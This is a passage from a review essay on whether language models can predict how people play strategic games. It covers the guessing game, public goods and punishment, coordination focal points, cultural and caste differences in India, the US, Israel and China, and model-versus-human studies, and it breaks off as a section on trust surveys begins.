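Familiarity probably matters as well. When the researchers asked the models to reproduce each game's instructions 100 times, the models succeeded in 75% to 100% of attempts for the guessing game and almost never for the 11–20 game. A model trained on many discussions of the guessing game can repeat the reasoning in them, including the common advice that 0 is the solution but that real people guess higher. Kader and Lee's results with *p* = 4/3 also suggest this. The reasoning is the same except that the guesses rise, from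 50 to 66.7 to 88.9, yet five of the six models showed no steps of reasoning. Most published versions use a *p* below 1, and Kader and Lee suggest that the models learned to count downwards.

Data from the unfamiliar game helps only to a limited extent. After Gao and colleagues trained GPT-4o on the original participants' choices and explanations, its answers were statistically indistinguishable from theirs, but this comparison used the same answers it had been trained on. *General Social Agents* (2025) also uses human data from this game, to build agents that can handle variants of it. Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments, gave varied answers, but their distribution didn't match the human one.

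Newer models have much less trouble with the reasoning itself. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The researchers altered existing games or invented new ones so that the models could not rely on published solutions. In one game, the correct choices for successive levels are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13, so a model that keeps subtracting 3 gets the fifth choice wrong. When the researchers told the models how deeply the opponent reasoned, the models remained accurate up to ten levels, well beyond what people manage. Their accuracy fell sharply when they had to work out the opponent's level from 30 of its past choices. They usually chose a correct response to the wrong level.

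If a model can respond correctly to an opponent at any level from 0 to 9, the depth measured from its choice in a particular game reflects the opponent level it predicts, not a limit on its reasoning. Predicting that level is harder than doing the arithmetic. It is therefore more useful to ask whether models can predict how deeply people reason than whether models reason more or less deeply than people.

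### Adjusting over repeated rounds

People change their guesses once they see results, so forecasting a later round requires predicting how they learn. Models learn in broadly the same direction as people. Kader and Lee had groups of eleven copies of a model play ten rounds with *p* = 2/3 and told them the average and the target after each round. Every model's guesses fell, and all except Gemini 1.5 Flash's were close to 0 by the end. The reasoning models got there fastest, at a pace comparable with people's. Lu also found that models converge on the equilibrium, although they show little strategic reasoning at first.

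A public goods game gave a very different result. In Teo's version, four players receive 20 tokens in each of ten rounds and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so the group gains from a contribution but the contributor loses 0.6. The equilibrium is to give nothing. In Teo's comparison data, people in the Swiss city of St. Gallen gave about half at first and then reduced their contributions by 0.91 tokens per round. The Qwen models' contributions rose slightly on average at every size, by between 0.13 and 0.24 tokens per round. Across 360 combinations of settings, the steepest fall was 0.63 tokens per round, and contributions fell in only a few combinations, all with the 3-billion-parameter model.

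The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, gave answers to hypothetical questions that were similar to people's. When Teo stated how much the others would give and asked for a contribution, the model gave between 0.47 and 0.70 tokens more for each extra token from the others, while people typically give 0.5 to 0.7 more. Yet when the model played with copies of itself, its contributions did not decline as people's do. Telling it that the current round was the last one also made almost no difference, although people tend to cut their contributions at the end. It did respond to the general type of game, giving 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end.

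Teo concludes that the models retrieve a level of play that fits the category of game and then stick to it. This is plausible for these models, but the make-up of the groups may also contribute. A human group contains people who give little from the start, and generous members cut back when they notice. Four copies of one model tend to give similar amounts, so none has much reason to change. A simulation with a realistic mix of players would be a fairer test. The falling guesses in Kader and Lee's experiment don't contradict Teo, since a player who sees the last target can improve just by guessing a little lower.

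The models differed most from people when players could punish each other. People contribute far more when they can pay to fine other members of their group. Teo cites an increase in final-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. Among the models, fines reduced final-round contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. Three of the six models fined the more generous players more heavily, even when nobody had yet fined anyone, so they weren't retaliating. The 32-billion model mostly fined those who gave little, but contributions still didn't rise. Anyone who used these simulations to decide whether fines encourage cooperation would get the wrong answer.

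More capable models can learn about an opponent faster than people do. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 411 people with four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1, over 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against simple computer opponents whose patterns an attentive player could exploit. The strongest models won more often than people. To find out why, the researchers used an automated search for short programs that predict a player's next move. The best program for Gemini 2.5 Pro tracked the opponent in a more elaborate way than the best program for people. A simulated population of such models would spot patterns that real people miss. The small Qwen models have the opposite fault, and both kinds of model would poorly predict what people do in later rounds.

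### Asking for the distribution itself

Most of these studies infer a model's prediction of other players' guesses from its own guess, and the synonyms and the two readings of the prompt show how unreliable that inference is. Asking for the prediction directly would be simpler. In the study by Trencsenyi and colleagues, the agents state a predicted number for their opponent before choosing their own, but the researchers compare the final choices with the human data. Comparing the predicted numbers with real opponents' guesses would show whether an agent predicted wrongly or responded poorly to a correct prediction.

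The average game scores in the benchmark by Huang and colleagues don't fill this gap because they combine nine scenarios, only one of which is the guessing game. The others include games about sharing, trust and risk, so a model could score well on average and still predict guesses poorly.

Knowing how people guess should also help a model win. The benchmark's best win rate against recorded human players was 17%. An average player in a group of *n* wins one time in *n*, so this rate would be above average in groups of six or more. It would still be no great success, because a player who knew the true mean could pick the target almost exactly. People do better than models in the Colonel Blotto game, in which players divide troops among several battlefields, and *Not Yet* (2026) attributes this to people's better-judged rules of thumb.

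Because the benchmark pools all its players, its game scores can't show whether models would predict different guesses for different groups. A researcher could test this more directly with existing human data by asking a model for the guesses of 18 first-year students and of 18 people at a conference. The test would check whether the predicted guesses average near 29 for the students and 19 for the conference audience, and whether more of the conference audience chooses 0.

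## How do coordination choices differ between cultures?

Coordination games are harder to forecast than the guessing game, where a forecaster who knows how many steps of reasoning people use can estimate their guesses. In a coordination game, careful reasoning can lead to any of the equilibria, so the outcome depends on what people expect of one another. Those expectations can differ between countries and between groups in one village.

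### What stands out, and to whom

The economist Thomas Schelling described how people solve such games in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In one of his informal experiments, people had to say heads or tails and succeeded only if they matched a partner. Random answers would match half the time, but 36 of 42 people said heads. If *N* people answer and nᵢ of them choose option *i*, the chance that two of them match is

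match rate = Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) ÷ [N(N − 1)],

which is 75% here. Heads was the focal point, the option that stood out to everyone. Schelling also asked where in New York people would try to meet someone if they had not agreed on a place. Most chose Grand Central Station. They came from New Haven, Connecticut, and trains from New Haven arrive at that station, so people from elsewhere might well have chosen a different place.

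An option can stand out to one person without being a good guess at what others will choose. Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden showed this in *The Nature of Salience* (1994), an experiment in which some British students answered questions freely and others tried to match a partner's answers. When asked to name a year, no more than 8% of the students answering freely gave the same year, but 61% of those trying to match wrote 1990. The most common colour was blue among students answering freely and red among those trying to match.

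Mehta and her colleagues call an option *primarily salient* if it comes to a person's mind first, and *secondarily salient* if the person expects it to come to other people's minds first. They add a third kind, *Schelling salience*, for an option picked out by a rule that would work well if everyone followed it. A forecaster who knew only people's favourite colours would have predicted blue in both groups.

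Secondary and Schelling salience can lead to different choices. Suppose two players must pick the same place from three beach resorts and an industrial town. A player who follows the cognitive hierarchy model asks where the other would go if they weren't trying to coordinate, and picks the most popular resort. A player who uses *team reasoning* instead asks which rule would serve both players best. The industrial town is the only option of its kind, so both can settle on it even if neither would want to go there. A forecaster therefore needs to know what a population likes to predict the first player's choice, and how it sorts things into categories to predict the second's.

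Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, tested these two theories in Amsterdam and Nottingham. One experiment strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. Drawing partly on questionnaires, the researchers concluded that the way players reason depends on the context of the decision, so the results don't necessarily show a difference between Dutch and British people. Researchers have since put questions from both experiments to language models.

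### Do collectivists coordinate better?

*Collectivism-individualism* (Mizrahi, Laufer and Zuckerman, 2020) looked for cultural differences in focal points by comparing 93 students at Ariel University in Israel with 95 at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. Each student saw boards with circles and squares and assigned every circle to a square, trying to match exactly the assignments of an unknown student from the same university. Students could assign each circle to the nearest square, keep neighbouring circles together, or divide the circles equally among the squares.

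Israeli and Chinese students coordinated almost equally well on average. Across the ten boards that everyone played, pairs of Israeli students matched 52.07% of the time and pairs of Chinese students 52.04%. The Chinese students did better on seven boards, by about 6 points on average, and the Israelis did better on three, by about 13 points. These averages don't support the researchers' conclusion that the Chinese students coordinated better, which they suggest may be due to China's more collectivist culture. The researchers report that nine of the ten differences are statistically significant, but they calculated each student's score against all the others in the group, so the scores aren't independent and the tests deserve some caution.

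The largest gap was on a symmetric board where none of the three rules gives an answer. The Israeli students matched 74% of the time and the Chinese students 49%, which is no better than chance. If they had only two options, about 85% of the Israelis must have chosen the same one, while the Chinese split almost evenly. Mizrahi and colleagues cite earlier evidence that Israelis treat items on the right as focal. This may be partly because Hebrew is read from right to left, which would have little to do with individualism.

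On another board, with a circle halfway between two squares, the Chinese students matched 48% of the time, the Israelis 34%, and British students in an earlier experiment 29%. The researchers note that Britain also scores higher than Israel on a scale of national individualism. Other boards, though, show the opposite pattern. The results fit better with the two groups noticing different things than with one group being generally better at coordinating.

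The Israeli group was less consistent than the Chinese group. About 23% of the Israelis belonged to two clusters of players who applied the rules inconsistently and matched others only moderately often, and the Chinese group had no such clusters. But once the researchers knew how often a student used each rule, adding the student's background raised the share of variation in coordination they could explain only from 89.8% to 90.3%. A forecaster who has never seen the individuals play would have to rely on their background much more.

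### Equal and unequal splits in India and the United States

Players in the circle game only wanted to match. Jackson and Xing (2014), in *Culture-dependent strategies in coordination games*, studied a game in which players also disagree about which match is best. They ran it online with over 1,000 people, mostly living in India or the United States. According to *Culture influences strategy in online coordination game* (2014), an announcement by the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, the two players in a pair could get 30 cents each, or one could get 50 cents and the other 20. Both got nothing unless they chose the same outcome.

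Let *e* be the probability that the partner chooses the equal split, *h* the probability that the partner asks for 50 cents, and *y* the probability that the partner settles for 20.

| A player's choice | Average earnings in cents |
|---|---|
| Equal split | 30*e* |
| Settle for 20 | 20*h* |
| Ask for 50 | 50*y* |

The equal split is the best choice if more than 62.5% of partners also choose it, whatever the rest do. Settling for 20 is better than the equal split only if partners are more than 1.5 times as likely to ask for 50 as to split equally. A player who settles for 20 therefore either expects many partners to ask for 50 or cares about something besides their own earnings.

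Most players chose the equal split, but people in India chose an unequal outcome significantly more often than people in the United States, sometimes even when they got the smaller amount. Jackson explained that a player who expects the other to choose an unequal split may be "willing to settle for the 20" rather than risk getting nothing. When the experimenters prompted players towards unequal play, the Indian participants responded more strongly than the Americans.

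Players predicted one another's choices more accurately when they came from the same country. Indian players could usually tell that other Indians would choose an unequal outcome, but they wrongly expected the same of Americans. Americans expected Indians to play like Americans. Jackson described this as people projecting their own culture onto the other.

That result sets a low human benchmark for cross-cultural forecasting. In the example of countries A and B, where 70% and 30% of people choose the risky option, someone from A who knows their own country perfectly and projects it onto B would predict 70% for both. The errors are 0 and 40 points, so the average squared error is 800. Predicting the overall average of 50% for both countries gives an error of 400. In general, if two countries of equal size differ by *d* points, projection gives an average squared error of d²/2, while the overall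 average gives d²/4. A model could therefore beat human forecasters without knowing anything about how the countries differ.

Players also coordinated less often, and earned less, with partners from the other country. This is weaker evidence of bad forecasting than the predictions themselves, because mixing two populations can reduce matching even if nobody forecasts anything. Suppose 80% of one population choose the equal split, 10% ask for 50 and 10% settle for 20. In another population, the shares are 50%, 25% and 25%. Pairs match 66% of the time within the first population and 37.5% within the second, or about 52% on average, but mixed pairs match only 45% of the time. If a study reports only how often mixed pairs fail, we can't tell whether the players misjudged each other or kept to their habits.

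### Gender in Norway and India

Adriani, Pompeo and Sonderegger (2022) asked in *Gender effects in the battle of the sexes* whether people play differently against men and women, and whether this depends on the country. In the battle of the sexes, a "hawkish" player insists on the equilibrium that pays them more. With payoffs of 10 and 7, playing hawkishly is the best response if the partner yields more than 7/17 (about 41%) of the time. Expecting women to yield more often than men could therefore be enough to make people more hawkish towards women.

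In India, less educated participants were more hawkish when they faced a woman, an effect found mostly among women. Highly educated Indians treated men and women alike. In Norway, highly educated men were more hawkish when they faced a man, while other Norwegians showed no such effect. Adriani and colleagues suggest that how much people dislike inequality depends on their co-player's gender, and that each country's norms shape this.

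A sample of Indian graduates would have shown no gender effect, and neither would a sample of Norwegians without higher education. A forecaster who knows only the country would therefore make wrong predictions about many of these people. The published paper cautiously describes the evidence as "consistent with" different patterns in the two countries. Because the effects appear at only one education level and mainly in one sex, they rest on much smaller groups than the whole sample and should be replicated before anyone uses them to score a model.

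### Two castes in the same villages

The gap between high- and low-caste men in the repeated stag hunt is easier to interpret than a gap between countries, because the men lived in the same villages and spoke the same language. Brooks and colleagues recruited 122 men from ten villages in Uttar Pradesh, in northern India, in 2006. Each man played five rounds with a partner of his own caste status and five with a partner of the other. Players never saw their partners and knew only their caste status and that they came from the same village. Players earned about one and a half times an unskilled worker's daily wage.

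In the first round, 68% of low-caste and 53% of high-caste men hunted stag. In a single round of this game, hunting stag is the better choice if the other player is more than 57% likely to do the same. This was true of the average low-caste man but not of the average high-caste man. Four rounds remained, however, so an early attempt at cooperation could still bring gains later.

The gap then widened. In the final round of a pairing, both players hunted stag in 73% of low-caste pairs, 50% of mixed pairs and 32% of high-caste pairs. Once both partners had hunted stag, about 90% of players did so again, whatever their caste. The castes differed most after a player hunted stag and lost 3 rupees because his partner had not. In the next round, 71% of low-caste men hunted stag again, but only 42% of high-caste men did.

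Brooks and colleagues think that many high-caste men saw the loss as an insult and retaliated. In a separate survey, they asked men what they would do if someone harmed them without clearly breaking the law, for example by damaging their property. Among high-caste men, 37% gave an aggressive response, compared with 17% of low-caste men. This fits the explanation, but the researchers acknowledge that their experiment can't prove that norms about honour caused the difference.

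They did find evidence against several alternative explanations. The gap in reactions to a loss remained after they controlled for land, schooling and housing, and it was larger among men living in mud huts, so wealth alone did not explain the retaliation. High-caste men also did not seem less trusting. In a separate trust game, 80% of them invested money with a high-caste partner, a slightly higher share than in the other caste pairings.

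Men's responses to a loss also depended on who caused it. With controls for wealth and schooling, high-caste men who lost to another high-caste man were 40 percentage points less likely to try again than low-caste men who lost to a low-caste partner. When the high-caste man's partner was low-caste, the difference was only 17 points and not statistically significant. A persona described only as "high-caste man" therefore omits the partner's caste, which a forecaster also needs to know.

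The low-caste men coordinated like the American students in earlier experiments, and the high-caste men did not, even though 60% of the high-caste men had finished high school, compared with 30% of the low-caste men. A forecaster who expected richer and better-educated people to behave more like Western students would therefore have predicted the opposite of what happened.

The human figures are also imprecise. With only about 30 pairs of high-caste men and 30 of low-caste men, the 41-point gap in the final round has a margin of error of roughly 23 points. A forecast of a 25-point gap would fall within that margin, but a forecast of no gap or a reversed one would fall well outside it.

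### How much of this is culture?

Researchers can measure whether people in two places play differently much more easily than they can show that culture is the reason. Jackson and Xing recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. This let them reach beyond university students, but Indians who work on the site are unlikely to be representative of a country where many people live in villages. Thirty cents also buys considerably more in India than in the United States, so the real stakes differed between the groups. If the instructions were in English, many of the Indian participants would also have been reading a second language. These problems don't make the measured difference false, but it is a difference between two groups of online workers, and a model's prediction about "Indians" may reasonably describe a different population.

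Differences between countries also depend on the situation. *Cooperation, decision time, and culture* describes online experiments in which 1,059 Americans and 337 Indians could contribute to a shared good over several rounds. At first, most Americans cooperated and most Indians did not. When their neighbours had not cooperated, however, large majorities of both groups refused to cooperate. Uncooperative partners therefore made the two groups' choices more similar, unlike in the stag hunt, where they made the two castes' choices diverge.

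Caste does not have one fixed effect on cooperation either. *Caste, efficiency and fairness with public goods and common pool resources* reports experiments in which groups made up only of high-caste villagers were the most efficient and groups made up only of low-caste villagers the least, the reverse of the stag hunt result. One possible reason is that the games give players different occasions to feel slighted. A model that learned from the stag hunt that high-caste Indians cooperate badly would mispredict behavior in the public goods and common pool resource games.

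Choices can also depend on a village's religious makeup. In *Religious fragmentation, social identity and cooperation* (Chakravarty, Fonseca and colleagues, 2015), 516 Hindu and Muslim villagers in India played the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. In religiously mixed villages, both groups cooperated more with members of their own religion than with the other group, although the effect was weaker in the stag hunt. Knowing both players' religions and the village's religious makeup therefore helps to predict their choices.

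Of these studies, the caste experiment comes closest to isolating culture, because it held the place, language, rules and team of experimenters constant and measured wealth and schooling. But caste also carries a long history of unequal power that no set of controls fully removes. The cause matters less for testing a forecast than whether the description given to the model matches the people whose choices were recorded. A description as specific as "high-caste men in rural Uttar Pradesh, playing five rounds with another high-caste man from the same village" is needed because "Indians" could mean any of the groups above, which played differently.

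## Can models predict what people will coordinate on?

Most studies of models in coordination games have the models play, usually with other models, and compare how often the players choose the same answer with how often human players do. These studies do not ask the models to predict what people will choose. A high match rate shows that models can find a common answer, but people might have settled on a different one.

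### Questions from Amsterdam and Nottingham

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models the multiple-choice questions that Bardsley and colleagues had used with about 50 participants in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each city had its own 14 questions. Participants were asked to choose an option (*pick*), guess what a partner would choose (*guess*), or try to choose the same option as a partner (*coordinate*). These instructions correspond roughly to primary, secondary and Schelling salience.

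Each model answered every question 90 times, 30 times in each of three random orders of the options. The researchers multiplied the match rate by the number of options to get a *normalised coordination index*, which averages 1 when choices are random. With five options, it is 5 if everyone agrees and 2.5 if half of all pairs match. The table gives average scores for people, three Llama models with 70 billion parameters and two Qwen models with 72 billion, all released in 2024. For the last two columns, the prompt also named the city.

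| | People | Llama | Qwen | Llama, city named | Qwen, city named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 | 2.34 | 2.98 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.00 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 | 2.59 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 | 2.48 | 2.47 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 | 2.47 | 2.58 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 | 2.66 | 2.31 |

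People matched only slightly more often than chance when picking, and much more often when coordinating. The models' scores changed far less, because models often give the same answer even when they have no reason to match. People did clearly better than the models in Nottingham once the researchers pooled answers from different model families. (The paper's text says that people also beat single families there, but these averages do not bear that out.)

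The table covers several Nottingham questions that the paper describes in detail. It shows what most people chose when they had a partner in mind and what the models tended to choose with the standard prompt.

| Options | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night, Wednesday evening | Saturday night | Split between two options |
| Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada, Ontario | Florida | Whichever came first |
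| 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981, 2000 | 2000 | Often 1979, the only prime number |
| Win champagne, chocolate, money, nothing, a trophy | Win money | Most often win chocolate |

A match rate reveals little about whether models know what people will choose, as the Florida question shows. When the prompt recommended choosing an option unlike the others, the models mostly chose Ontario, the only option outside the United States. Their index when coordinating was 2.86, compared with 2.88 for people, so about 57% of pairs matched in each group, even though people had converged on Florida. On the prize question, the same hint led the models to choose "win nothing".

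In these examples, people in Nottingham coordinated on attractive options, such as Florida and money, rather than the odd one out in each set. People in Amsterdam shifted towards the odd one out when they had to coordinate.

The standard guess and coordinate prompts described the partner as another language model, so the models' wrong answers don't necessarily mean that they misjudge people. Choosing the first option would work perfectly with a partner who sees the same list and does the same. It probably scores badly here only because the score combines answers from three different orderings of the options. Giving GPT-oss-120B, an open reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, more time to reason did not help. It often wrote a longer justification but still chose the first option.

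In the prompt that named the city, both players were from there, and the task was to choose something a person from there would like. This prompt raised the average index in every row of the first table. On the question about times of the week, models now almost always chose Saturday night, as most people did. But on the question about years, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978, when Nottingham Forest football club won the league, although most people had chosen 2000. It also chose red from a list of colours because red is the club's colour. Aharon and colleagues consider this overthinking, but red was also the most common choice among Mehta's British students when they tried to match. The prompt both named the city and changed the partner from a model to a person, so we can't tell which change made the difference.

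A better measure of what a model knows about people is how often it matches them. Aharon and colleagues pooled human answers with answers from GPT-oss-120B. With the standard prompt, this lowered the index for coordinating in Nottingham by 0.87, from about 2.18 to 1.31. If half the pool came from each source, then

pooled index = ¼ × (people with people) + ¼ × (model with model) + ½ × (model with people).

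The model's index with itself should be at least 1, so its index with people should be at most about 1.03. GPT-oss-120B therefore matched people no more often than random choice would. When the prompt named the city, pooling lowered the index by only 0.49, although some of that improvement may come from the model agreeing more with itself.

The model did better when it played a different game against recorded choices by students. In this game, two players separately decide which of them should get each disc on a board. If they choose the same player, that player gets the disc's value. If they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. GPT-oss earned 29.1 points in one seat and 33.6 in the other, while students playing one another earned 23.8 and 27.6. But a rule that gives each disc to the nearer player earned more, with 31.7 and 37.3. The students apparently used nearness as a focal point, and a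 forecaster could use it without a language model.

### What Americans and models name

Open questions avoid the problem of option order. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 301 people in the United States and 16 models to name things such as a city, a colour or a month. Some participants could name anything, some were rewarded for matching a partner's answer, and others were rewarded for giving a different one. People were paired with other people, and models with other models. The researchers ran each model, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, 50 times on each of 12 topics in each condition. They collected the data in November 2025.

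| | No incentive | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 3.5% |
| Two copies of the same model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

When copies of a model tried to match each other's answers, they succeeded more than twice as often as people did, but they already matched 58% of the time without any incentive. Two copies of a program that always answered "Toyota" would match every time without any information about people or each other.

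When they were trying to match, people and models had the same most common answer on only four of the 12 topics. Those answers were blue, rose, pizza and honesty. The middle columns show the percentages of people and of models that gave each answer.

| Topic | People's top answer | Models' top answer | Share of people giving the models' answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | New York (50%) | Paris (53%) | 23% |
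| Car maker | Ford (47%) | Toyota (98%) | 23% |
| Athlete | Michael Jordan (28%) | LeBron James (37%) | 21% |
| Letter | A (73%) | E (50%) | 6% |
| Month | November (36%) | January (51%) | 29% |
| Number | 2 (33%) | 1 (79%) | 22% |
| Shape | Square (49%) | Circle (63%) | 23% |
| Disease | Cancer (51%) | Influenza (33%) | 5% |

E is a defensible answer because it is the most common letter in English text, but most people chose A. Ford and New York are natural choices for Americans, while Toyota and Paris might be better guesses for a partner who could be from anywhere. People probably chose November because they took part on 24 November, so a model that doesn't know the date can't predict that answer. Only 11% of the group without an incentive named November.

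Averaged over the 12 topics, a model would match a person about 30% of the time, which is practically the same as the rate for two people. This estimate multiplies the share of people who gave each common answer by the share of models that gave it, then adds up the results. A forecaster who knew the focal points could do much better, since naming people's most common answer on every topic would match 49% of the time. Always naming the top answer from a survey of Americans who answered without any incentive would match about 41% of the time. The survey's top answer is the same as people's most common answer on nine of the 12 topics, while the models' top answer is the same on only four.

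The models were trying to match another model in this experiment, so they might choose differently for a human partner. Ballestero and colleagues repeated it with prompts that described the partner as "another person". The models then mentioned a human partner much more often in their written reasoning, but the rate at which they matched copies of themselves hardly changed. The researchers also gave models personas with the age, gender, occupation, ethnicity and education of the study's human participants. This brought the match rates closer to those of people, but match rates don't measure whether the answers themselves became more like people's.

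When rewarded for giving different answers, two copies of a model still gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for two people. Models often avoided obvious answers by choosing the same less obvious ones. When asked for a letter, they chose Q about a third of the time, and when asked for a city, they most often chose Kyoto and Ulaanbaatar. The match rate ranged from 11% for DeepSeek-R1 to 93% for Gemma 3 27B, which gave nearly the same answers whatever the incentive. When models were told to list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, copies matched only 12% of the time. Simulating a population with copies of one model could therefore greatly overstate how often people who are trying to avoid each other choose the same road or apply for the same job.

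### Predicting a partner without acting on it

Models' choices may also understate how well they can predict a partner. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, play ten rounds of the battle of the sexes with payoffs of 10 and 7. People who play this game repeatedly often take turns, so that each gets their preferred outcome half the time. The researchers wrote a simple program that alternates in this way, starting with GPT-4's preferred option.

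GPT-4 chose its own preferred option in every round. It matched the program in five rounds and earned 50 points, but it would have earned 85 by following the program's alternation. Changing the order and names of the options, the payoffs or the story around the game did not fix this.

The researchers then asked GPT-4 to predict the program's next move. It predicted the alternation correctly from round 5 when it was playing, and from round 3 when it was observing a game between two others. It could therefore recognise the pattern but did not use it. When the prompt asked for a prediction before each choice, GPT-4 began to take turns from round 5. In an experiment with 195 people, those who played against the version that predicted first coordinated more often, earned more, and were more likely to believe that their partner was human.

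This is good evidence that a model can be better at predicting than its play suggests, but the prediction was easy. GPT-4 had seen several rounds of a perfectly regular pattern, and recognising it required no knowledge of a population. A forecaster usually has to predict the first round too, and real people alternate less reliably.

*The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models* (Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea, 2026) tested four open models on all 144 single-round games in which two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes from worst to best. Eighteen of these games have two equilibria. In nine, one equilibrium is better for both players, as in the stag hunt. In the other nine, the players prefer different equilibria, as in the battle of the sexes. The researchers paired each model's answer as the first player with its answer as the second, and counted how often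 the two choices formed an equilibrium. They made the same calculation from 451 sessions in which people had played every game.

People's choices formed an equilibrium 47% to 53% of the time, and GPT-oss-120B's did so 44% to 56% of the time. The higher figure in each range probably comes from the games with one equilibrium that is better for all players, since the researchers report that people and GPT-oss both leaned towards it. The choices of the other three models, Llama 3.1 70B and two versions of Qwen2.5 72B, formed an equilibrium only 17% to 33% of the time.

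Two of the four possible outcomes in each of these games are equilibria, so players who chose at random would succeed half the time. GPT-oss matched the human rate, which is close to chance. The other three models did worse than chance because they chose consistently but took too little account of the other player. In the battle of the sexes, two players who both insist on their preferred option never match. A level-1 player chooses its preferred option because that has the higher expected payoff against someone who chooses at random, and these models mostly played like level-1 players. Human choices also averaged close to level 1, but they varied much more, so people sometimes matched by accident.

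Ferraz and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a prompt, to detect whether a game's payoffs favoured a particular action. The classifiers worked for the model's own payoffs but did no better than chance for the opponent's. This fits the level-1 play of the three weaker models, but it can't fully explain their failures, because the classifiers gave the same result for GPT-oss, which coordinated much better. The opponent's incentives might also be present in a form that a simple classifier can't detect.

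Post-training does not seem to explain the poor coordination either. One of the Qwen models was post-trained and the other was not, yet they made the same choice in 96% of cases. But the study did not require any of the four models to predict people's choices, so it cannot show whether their predictions would have been correct.

### Groups that adjust to one another

People often need several attempts to coordinate, as each person reacts to how the others have just changed. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026) studied this with a game where 2 to 17 players each submit a number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. Players have 15 rounds to reach the target. In half of the games, they learn only whether their total was too high or too low, and in the other half they also learn by how much.

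Each player has to predict how much the others will adjust. If three players learn that their total is 30 too low and each adds 30, they overshoot by 60, whereas adding 10 each would hit the target. The table shows the average number of rounds needed, counting unsolved games as 15 rounds. The models reasoned step by step before each answer, and the human data come from an experiment published in 2011.

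| | 2–3 players, exact error | 2–3 players, direction only | 10–17 players, exact error | 10–17 players, direction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 | 9.3 | 11.1 | 12.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 12.0 | 12.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.0 | 8.1 | 15.0 | 14.6 |
| Llama 3.3 | 10.3 | 7.2 | 14.8 | 14.1 |

In small groups that knew only the direction of the error, all three models coordinated faster than people. But people needed less than half as many rounds when they saw the exact error than when they knew only its direction, while Gemini and Llama needed more. A simulation with either model would wrongly predict that more precise feedback slows a small group down.

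Overreacting slowed the models down. After seeing the exact error, human groups corrected about 77% of it on average, which left them closer to the target on the same side. Groups of models corrected about 139%, so they overshot by more than a third of the original error and had to come back. People also changed their numbers less often as they approached the target. In large groups that saw the exact error, 19% of people kept the same number for a whole game, so the others had fewer players' changes to predict. No model did this. Human groups also improved from one game to the next, while most groups of models did not.

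Groups that mixed different models did no better than groups of identical copies, which suggests that the overreaction does not come from copies often submitting identical numbers. Maini and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-14B to keep its number more often, and groups often solved the most games when it sometimes kept its number and sometimes changed it. Simulating a human group would therefore require the right mix of steady and responsive players, which may differ from one population to another.

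### Forecasting differences between countries

No published study appears to test whether models can predict the difference Jackson and Xing found between players in India and the United States, or any similar difference between populations in a coordination game. The Amsterdam and Nottingham study comes closest, because one of its prompts named the city. But the questions differed between the two cities, so it can't show whether a model would predict different answers to the same question.

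Two other studies cover parts of the problem. *FAIRGAME* (2025) had models play the battle of the sexes in several languages, and all of them cooperated most when the prompt was in French. Language therefore affects how models play, but the study has no data from French speakers to test whether the difference is realistic. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) uses choices by 78,657 people from more than 35 countries, but none of its eight games is a pure coordination game.

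The indirect evidence gives only modest reason to expect that models can predict what people will coordinate on. Naming a place can move a model's answers towards those of the people who live there, as with Saturday night, but it can also move them towards a well-documented local fact that people ignore. Even without being told where their partners live, models match Americans about as often as Americans match one another, though less often than a simple survey would. None of this evidence shows how well models would do in India, where different options may stand out to players.

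A model needs to predict the share of people who choose each option, not just the most common choice. Most of Jackson and Xing's players chose the equal split, but the share who did so differed between the two countries. A model that predicted only the most common choice would give the equal split for both and miss this difference. Simulated players could easily miss it too, since copies of a model tend to make the same choice. Asking a model for the shares directly is more promising, because Huang and colleagues found that general-purpose models describe human distributions much better than they reproduce them through repeated choices.

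Mizrahi and colleagues gave the same boards to Israeli and Chinese students, so those boards would suit such a test. A researcher could ask a model how each group would assign the circles, then compare the predicted match rates with the real ones. On the symmetric board, for example, the model should predict that the Israeli students match much more often than the Chinese students. The researcher would also need unpublished boards, since the old results may be in the model's training data.

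## Do models reproduce differences in trust between countries?

Someone deciding whether to hunt stag needs some idea of how reliable other people are. Survey researchers have measured how much people trust others in general in far more countries than experimenters have studied with coordination games, so surveys offer a much larger test of whether models can predict how populations differ. People may not act on their survey answers when they play a game, but we can still check whether a model predicts those answers correctly for each population.

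### The trust question

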